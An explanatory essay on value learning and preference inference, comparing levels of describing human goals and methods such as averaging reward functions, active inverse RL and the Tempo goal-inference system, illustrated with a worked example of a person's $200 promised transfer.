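Steiner thinks it is a mistake to look for the one true set of human values. When he says "I like dancing" and "I like tasting sugar", he is using a different model of himself each time. In the first, dancing is a chunk of his day, like playing computer games or taking the bus. In the second, the taste of sugar is a brief sensation, like feeling sandpaper or stretching his back. Both models are useful, and neither includes everything that matters to him. A program that used only the second might keep him at home eating sugar and never let him go dancing, which he says would obviously be wrong.

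Steiner also says that he doesn't want an observer to describe him in the finest possible detail. At the extreme, the observer would conclude that he wanted whatever he did, or that he wants to obey the laws of physics. He therefore proposes that a program should learn how people want to be modelled, along with their other preferences. He thinks it is fine for people to want to be modelled a certain way without a deeper justification.

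Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that Steiner could leave out the models and say that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict. His example is the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person. Byrnes likes saving lives and dislikes killing, and here he can't satisfy both. Steiner was happy with this wording but doubted that such preferences act like separate agents that bargain with one another. He pictures something closer to ten thousand overlapping models than a couple of dozen distinct agents.

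Byrnes's wording is simpler and works well when both preferences concern the same kind of thing, such as people's lives. But to compare an evening's dancing with a spoonful of sugar, an observer has to describe both in the same terms. The evening contains thousands of sensations, including sore feet, and adding up how pleasant each one was might give a different answer from asking whether it was a good evening. Steiner lists such comparisons among the unsolved problems.

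Steiner's proposal is also circular, because a program has to model people somehow before it can learn how they want to be modelled. He accepts this, and says that the program's final model will depend partly on its initial one. A more practical worry is that people may want a flattering description. The donor who gives only when the charity publishes his name would probably like a program to treat him as generous. If it did, it might send his money anonymously to the most effective charity, and he would be disappointed without knowing why. A program could reduce this risk by comparing how people want to be modelled with how they behave, as Steiner recommends for other stories people tell about themselves, but it would then sometimes have to overrule their wishes.

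### Can one level explain another?

Steiner treats the levels as separate models that somebody has to reconcile. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that many of them are already connected, because people value some things as a means to others. He points out that he has never shown by his behaviour that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone could infer it from his wish to stay healthy.

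His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Standard IRL might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome o from its value in itself, r(o), and the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)]

The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. The sign ¬ means "not". Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. The first bracket is −4 and the second is −10, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her, even if she places no value on the vaccination itself. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

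This explains how several descriptions of Maya's transfer can all be correct. She values the tap because it makes the transfer, and the transfer because it keeps her promise. An observer would still need to find out where r stops being zero. If she paid her brother even after he had received $200 from someone else and told her he no longer needed the money, that would suggest she values keeping her word for its own sake, or at least for some reason other than his need.

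The formula also corrects the model of the person who studies for 99 days, because studying can have a high value even if r is negative. But an observer must not count the same value twice. If having the flu would make Miriam miss a week of work, the −100 already includes the lost week. Listing the week as a second effect of the vaccine would make vaccination seem more valuable to her than it is. An observer would make the same error by counting the value of Maya's tap once for the transfer and again for the promise.

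De Font-Reaulx says that cognitive neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people compute expected values in this way. Even so, his method assumes that people pursue means because they want the ends. That is a fairly mild normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer needs. The assumption also leaves open several explanations for the same action, since Miriam might have been vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx also raises the problem of false beliefs. If someone smokes only because they wrongly think it is almost harmless, he considers it an open question whether a program should help them smoke.

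### How far up should a helpful program look?

People explain events at a level that suits their purpose. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) contrast two accounts of why a vase broke: cracks spread through a network of molecules, and the cat knocked it off the shelf. Both are accurate, but only the second would help someone protect the next vase.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related distinction between two aims for a program that learns what people want. A narrow value learner learns a person's current subgoals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious one learns what the person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died. It might adopt completely different subgoals if it predicted that they would serve the person's long-term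 aims better.

The ambitious approach requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Christiano suspects that in many such cases there is no single thing the person wants. The narrow approach avoids many of these questions, but a program limited to people's own subgoals may never find plans much better than theirs. Christiano thinks the narrow approach could still achieve a lot, because people's subgoals include understanding what they want and staying in control of their AI systems. A program that helped with those subgoals would leave people to work out the long-term questions.

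Rohin Shah uses "narrow" differently in *What is narrow value learning?*, where it means producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting this to carry over to new circumstances. By that standard, the enjoyment model might be good enough for a study assistant, since the assistant would bring the right books for 99 days.

Christiano's narrow learner would have to know about the exam as well. An ambitious learner might consider the career the exam was meant to lead to and suggest a route that required no exam. The student might welcome or resent the suggestion, and the learner could not tell which from 99 days of studying.

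## How can a system choose a level, or use several at once?

A designer can choose a level of description based on what the program will do with the inferred preferences. For example, a program that fetches a student's books and one that suggests careers need different descriptions of the same 99 days. Designers can also combine several descriptions, look for a situation where the descriptions lead to different predictions, or ask the person.

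| Strategy | What it costs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the level by the decision | A new record for each kind of decision | Someone reuses the preferences for a different decision |
| Keep several descriptions and average | More computation, and a weight for each description | The average hides a disagreement, or every description omits the same thing |
| Seek a situation that separates the descriptions | Time, and some control over what the person faces | The new situation differs in more than one way |
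| Ask the person | The person's attention | They accept a flattering or vague answer |

### Fixing the level by the decision

A description is detailed enough when no further distinction would change what the program does. A program that only has to place a confirm button needs just the motor record of Maya's taps, because her promise doesn't affect where her thumb lands. A program that decides whether to warn her about low savings needs the financial record and probably the social one too. A fraud detector can treat gifts and loans alike, but a program that reminds people to expect repayment has to distinguish them.

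*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2025) chooses the level according to the most immediate use of the inferred goal. Its program, Poppins, watches someone's browser, infers what they want to do at that moment, such as clarify the contribution in an abstract, and builds a small software tool to help. In a test with 205 people and 410 examples of their own work, the inferred goals scored 1.92 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3. Output that used those goals beat output from an ordinary language model in 66 to 71% of comparisons.

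Lam and colleagues argue that goals are easier to infer over short periods, much as a curve looks straight over a small enough interval. But a goal inferred this way may not match what the person wants over a longer period. For example, a writer may be polishing a paragraph to put off rewriting the whole argument, and a tool that helps with the polishing would also help them avoid the rewrite.

The same limit applies when someone reuses inferred preferences. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one kitchen, a robot that will only work there can use either. In a different kitchen, where the robot can do things nobody demonstrated, the two may lead to different behaviour.

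### Averaging over several descriptions

Averaging over descriptions is simplest when they all concern the same preferences. Cundy and Filan, for instance, sum over skill sequences, weighting each way of dividing the actions by how well it explains them. Motor and social records are harder to combine because their reward functions score different things.

An observer can include several levels in one model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person as caring about single steps, whole trajectories, and more abstract versions of each. For Maya, these might be a tap, the sequence from promise to payment, "a payment" and "a kept promise". The observer estimates how much she cares about each. This takes more data and risks the double counting that de Font-Reaulx's formula has to avoid.

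Alternatively, an observer can infer a separate reward function from each source and then combine them. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant must book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. Her words suggest that an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, and her past choices suggest the opposite. The table shows each flight's penalty, so lower numbers are better.

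| Flight | Penalty according to her words | Penalty according to her choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

The average favours the $2 flight, which neither source ranks first. That is a reasonable choice if the assistant can't reach Alice, but an assistant that keeps only the average has no record that the sources disagreed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to keep treating all four flights as possible favourites and to check with Alice before booking.

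Bayes' rule normally combines two sources by multiplying their likelihoods, which works if the observer has modelled both correctly. When the sources conflict, at least one model is wrong, and every candidate reward function may be very improbable under one model or the other. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one hides this, as it does when a plan recogniser's list of possible goals omits the true one.

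Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose simulating someone who follows one reward function part of the time and the other the rest of the time, in many different proportions, then fitting a new reward function to each mixture. They proved that following any of the fitted functions, with the same degree of noise, gives an expected true reward at least as high as following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee helps little if both originals are bad, as they would be if neither source recorded what Alice cares about.

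A program can also divide the same behaviour in two ways and reconcile the results. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that groups screenshots and clicks into actions, actions into activities, and activities into tasks. It then divides each task both by purpose and by procedure. If someone sets up accounts for two reviewers, the division by purpose might have one goal per reviewer, while the division by procedure has a single routine that the person repeats. The program merges the two divisions into one tree, splitting or joining units where they conflict.

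In 38 recorded work sessions, the program used the division by procedure to correct the boundaries of 64.5% of the units in the division by purpose, and used the division by purpose to correct 21.9% of the units in the division by procedure. A language model judged 74.9% of the step descriptions accurate after merging, compared with 63.2% when the program used procedure alone. The two divisions evidently contain different information. But because a recording doesn't show what the person decided against, the finished tree can represent sequences and repetition but not a choice between alternatives, which is a serious gap for preference inference.

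Averaging or merging descriptions can't restore something that all of them leave out, and rare events are easy to leave out. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) reports that when a program inferred activities from Microsoft Word logs, the activities that made up less than 10% of the data often changed from run to run. For example, "document navigation" was sometimes absorbed into a broader group. Maya's promises to her brother probably make up far less than 10% of what she does on her phone, so they could be lost in the same way.

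### Finding a situation that separates the descriptions

More observations of the same situation may not help, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore proposes watching the person in several environments, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a two-phase method. The program first observes the person in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as other methods to learn a reward function that worked equally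 well across environments.

The observer must already know which features the reward depends on. The method could estimate how much Maya values promises compared with savings only if a designer had listed both as features. Someone choosing between levels can still use the idea by writing down what each description predicts in several situations and looking for the situation where the predictions differ most.

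Villin and colleagues recommend their approach when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to get, as in a robotics laboratory or a driving simulator. In daily life, the reverse is usually true. An assistant can't arrange for Maya's brother to need money, and it would be wrong to try. It can wait for circumstances to change, or learn from choices it would offer her anyway, such as where to put a refund. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats people's time as scarce. Its method requests the demonstrations that should reveal the most, and asks for whole trajectories, whereas most methods ask what the person would do in one isolated state.

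A natural change rarely alters only one thing. If Maya turns down a $200 coat, she may be saving money or she may dislike the coat. The observer needs to see her refuse several different things before saving becomes the best explanation.

### Tempo asks people to correct its account of their goals

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, describe Tempo, a system from Stanford University that infers people's long-term goals from screenshots and then lets them correct the result. It uses four levels:

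- Operations are what happens on the screen, such as a click or a scroll, with no claim about why.
- Actions are runs of operations with one intention. Tempo grouped messaging a friend about football, searching for news of Gareth Bale's retirement and reading his biography as one action, following up on the conversation.
- Activities are recurring patterns of actions with a common motive, such as managing homesickness through food, news, music and family messages.
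- Strivings are long-term goals that several activities serve, such as preserving family ties while living abroad.

In Tempo, a language model builds each level from the one below. An action can belong to several activities and an activity can serve several strivings, so Tempo does not have to choose between making tea and hosting a guest. Before the recording starts, users answer twelve questions about their roles, routines, worries and priorities. The questions don't ask for their goals directly.

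Users can rewrite, move, merge or remove what Tempo infers. While trying the system, Sapkota noticed that it had misfiled some administrative Slack messages, about ethics approval and coordinating a paper, as engagement with the laboratory's community. Tempo had taken this activity as evidence of a larger goal, building professional visibility. When Sapkota removed the activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings into one. The intermediate level made the mistake easy to find, because Sapkota could see which messages supported the goal without searching through hundreds of screenshots.

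Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people, 14 of whom completed the study with enough data. Tempo ran on participants' own computers for a week, alongside two reduced versions that used the same screenshots. One had the four levels but not the self-description. The other had neither and inferred strivings directly from recent observations. Participants then rated each striving and each version's whole set, without knowing which version had produced them. Except in the first row, the ratings in the table are averages on a scale from −3 to 3.

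| What people rated | Full Tempo | Without the self-description | Without the hierarchy or the self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strivings with an accuracy rating of 1 or more | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| The striving captures something that currently matters to me | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| The set captures what I am trying to achieve | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| The set shows goals or connections I hadn't thought about | 0.36 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
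| The set reflects what matters to me, not just what I happen to do | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The hierarchy made the set of strivings more representative, though it did not make individual strivings more accurate. In a regression that combined the last three rows and controlled for the number of strivings, adding the hierarchy raised ratings by 0.721 points (p < 0.05). The 95% confidence interval is 0.10 to 1.34, so the true effect could be small or very large. The hierarchical versions also produced fewer strivings per person. A flat list can thus be mostly accurate and still give a poor picture of what someone cares about. This matters for preference inference because a program has to weigh goals against one another.

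The self-description improved ratings of individual strivings (β = 0.290, p < 0.05), mainly by making them closer to what currently mattered to people. It had no significant effect on ratings of the whole set. The version with neither feature scored 1.38 for what currently mattered, close to the full system's 1.46. Nobody tested a flat version with the self-description, so it is unknown whether it would have done as well.

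The self-description also caused confident mistakes. One person objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." Another thought Tempo had read too much into mundane actions because of the answers they had given at the start. If Maya had mentioned that she worried about money, a system like this might interpret every later payment as related to that worry.

People also edited strivings in two displays, one with the hierarchy and one with only the raw screenshots as evidence. Ratings for understanding why the system had inferred a goal averaged 2.14 with the hierarchy and 0.00 with screenshots. The two displays showed strivings from different versions, which may explain part of the gap. Knowing that a goal was wrong did not always help people correct it. One person wanted Tempo to suggest several replacements because "I don't really know what the goal is myself."

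Several people accepted strivings they found validating without checking the evidence. This resembles the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague personality descriptions as true of themselves in particular. When a user rewrites a label, Tempo keeps the user's exact wording, and its code blocks later changes to it. That stops the system from overruling people, but the donor who gives only when the charity publishes his name could call himself generous, and no later evidence would change the label.

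Being watched also changed what people did. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. Eleven of the 14 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers who used one computer for both work and private life, and Tempo captured little about their relationships or health. It would probably work less well for someone who does less on a laptop.

### Where other user models stop

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) try only to predict what a person will do next. They labelled more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people and trained a system called LongNAP on them. A language model judged that 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions matched the person's next actions well. They chose short actions partly because these suit programs that operate computers, and they note that higher-level labels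 would need screenshots covering a longer period.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system with no fixed levels. It keeps a list of statements about the person, each with a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. The list can include both "is invited to a friend's wedding" and the more speculative "needs to buy or rent a suit". When 18 people checked statements it had inferred from their last 200 emails, 76% were accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. But a phishing email led it to attribute an interest to one person with fairly high confidence. Such a list can include both Maya's promise and her fall in savings, but it doesn't represent which explains the other.

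*PersonalAlign* (2026) introduces a phone assistant that infers preferences and routines but goes no further. It uses them to fill in vague instructions and to offer help before anyone asks. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of what each kind of system might infer from Maya's phone.

| System | Highest level it infers | Possible entry for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | The next few actions | Opens the banking app |
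| Poppins | The goal of the moment | Send $200 to her brother |
| Jiang and colleagues' program | The objective of a task | Settle what she owes her brother |
| *PersonalAlign* | Preferences and routines | Prefers to pay by bank transfer |
| General user model | No fixed level | May have agreed to help her brother |
| Tempo | Long-term goals | Supporting her family |

None of these entries settles whether Maya minds seeing her savings fall. The systems could pick up the promise if she made it in a text message, but not if she made it over dinner. Tempo and the general user model also filter out private information, and both give banking logins as an example, so their records might contain the promise but not the payment.

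### What should an assistant conclude from Maya's transfer?

Maya can care about both her promise and her savings, so an assistant should estimate the two separately. Suppose keeping her word is worth 3 units to her if promises matter to her and 0 if they don't. Parting with $200 is worth −2 units if savings matter to her and 0 if they don't. Helping her brother is worth 1 unit in any case, and β is 1. The assistant starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%.

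The transfer alone is weak evidence, because three of the four combinations make it likely. A better test is what she does with $200 she hasn't promised to anyone. Suppose a shop refunds her $200, and she moves it to her savings instead of spending it on something worth 1 unit to her.

| What matters to Maya | After the transfer | After she also saves the refund | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
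| Promises and savings | 31% | 49% | Remind her of promised payments early, so she can plan for them, and keep warning her about low savings |
| Promises only | 34% | 20% | Remind her of promised payments and stop the warnings |
| Savings only | 9% | 15% | Keep the warnings and suggest sending less |
| Neither | 26% | 15% | Make payments quicker and stop the warnings |

After the transfer, the assistant assigns a 60% probability to Maya being indifferent to saving. After she saves the refund, that falls to 35%. The probability that promises matter to her rises from 65% to 70%, even though the refund had nothing to do with a promise, because if she likes to save, she needed a stronger reason to pay her brother.

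The assistant could also ask, "If you hadn't promised your brother the money, what would you have done with it?" If she says she would have left it in her savings, she was probably paying in spite of wanting to save. If she says she would have spent it on something else, it is more likely that she is indifferent to saving. If she says she would have sent it anyway, that suggests she was motivated by her brother's welfare. As the coffee experiment suggests, the assistant should ask only after the payment has gone through.

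Giving promises a starting probability of only 50% may be too cautious. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with German university students, most of whom kept their word even when it took money and effort. People might do this because they value keeping their word or because they don't want to disappoint anyone. *Why do people keep their promises?* reports an experiment designed to separate these motives, and finds that changes in what the other person expected could not account for the effect of promises. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?*, reached a similar conclusion with a game in which one player trusts another with money. These results are averages over groups, though, so Maya's own choices should soon count for more.

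She may also have paid under pressure. *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (2016) describes an experiment in rural Kenya that varied whether other people could see the returns on participants' investments. Women chose investments that hid how much money they started with, even though this lowered their expected earnings, and the effect was largest for those with relatives present. If Maya paid a fee to keep some money where her brother couldn't see it, she probably wouldn't want an assistant to keep reminding her what she had agreed to give him.

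### What should it do while it is still unsure?

The right response depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probabilities. Gumbo, an assistant built on the general user model, decides whether to interrupt someone by comparing expected benefits and costs. Let P be the probability that the person would welcome a suggestion, B the benefit if they do, C₁ the cost of an unwelcome suggestion and C₂ the cost of withholding a welcome one. Gumbo interrupts if:

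P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

Rearranging gives:

P > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂)

A designer can apply the same rule to Maya. Suppose a needless reminder about a promise irritates her by 1 unit, while a useful one benefits her by 4 and omitting it harms her by 5. The assistant should then remind her if it is more than 10% sure that promises matter to her. Compared with leaving the savings warnings on, turning them off might spare her 1 unit of annoyance if she is indifferent to saving, but harm her by 19 if she isn't and overdraws her account. The assistant should therefore turn them off only if it is more than 95% sure that she is indifferent. If it is 70% sure that promises matter to her and 35% sure that she is indifferent to saving, it should send the reminders and keep the warnings.

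These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates of harm used to set them. Gumbo gets its estimates from a language model, and it still let through so many suggestions that its designers added a limit of one a minute. They also don't let it take steps with irreversible side effects, so it can look for a place to rent a suit but can't order one. By the same rule, Maya's assistant could fill in a payment and leave her to confirm it.

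Suppose Maya has promised her brother another $200 by Friday, but her savings are low. The assistant should help her pay if the promise matters more to her, or keep the money if her savings do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a similar conflict in a simulated kitchen, where one reward function favoured cake and another avocado toast. Both foods start with dough, so the researchers wanted the program to make the dough and then stop. Maya's assistant could offer to set the $200 aside in a separate part of her account, where she can't spend it by accident but can still send it to her brother or return it to her savings.

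To make the program stop, Krasheninnikov and colleagues penalise any action that leaves it less able to satisfy a possible reward function than doing nothing would. Doing nothing therefore never incurs a penalty, which is fine in the kitchen because the flour will keep. But if Maya's assistant waits until Saturday for her instructions, she will have broken her promise, so it has to ask her while she still has time to pay.
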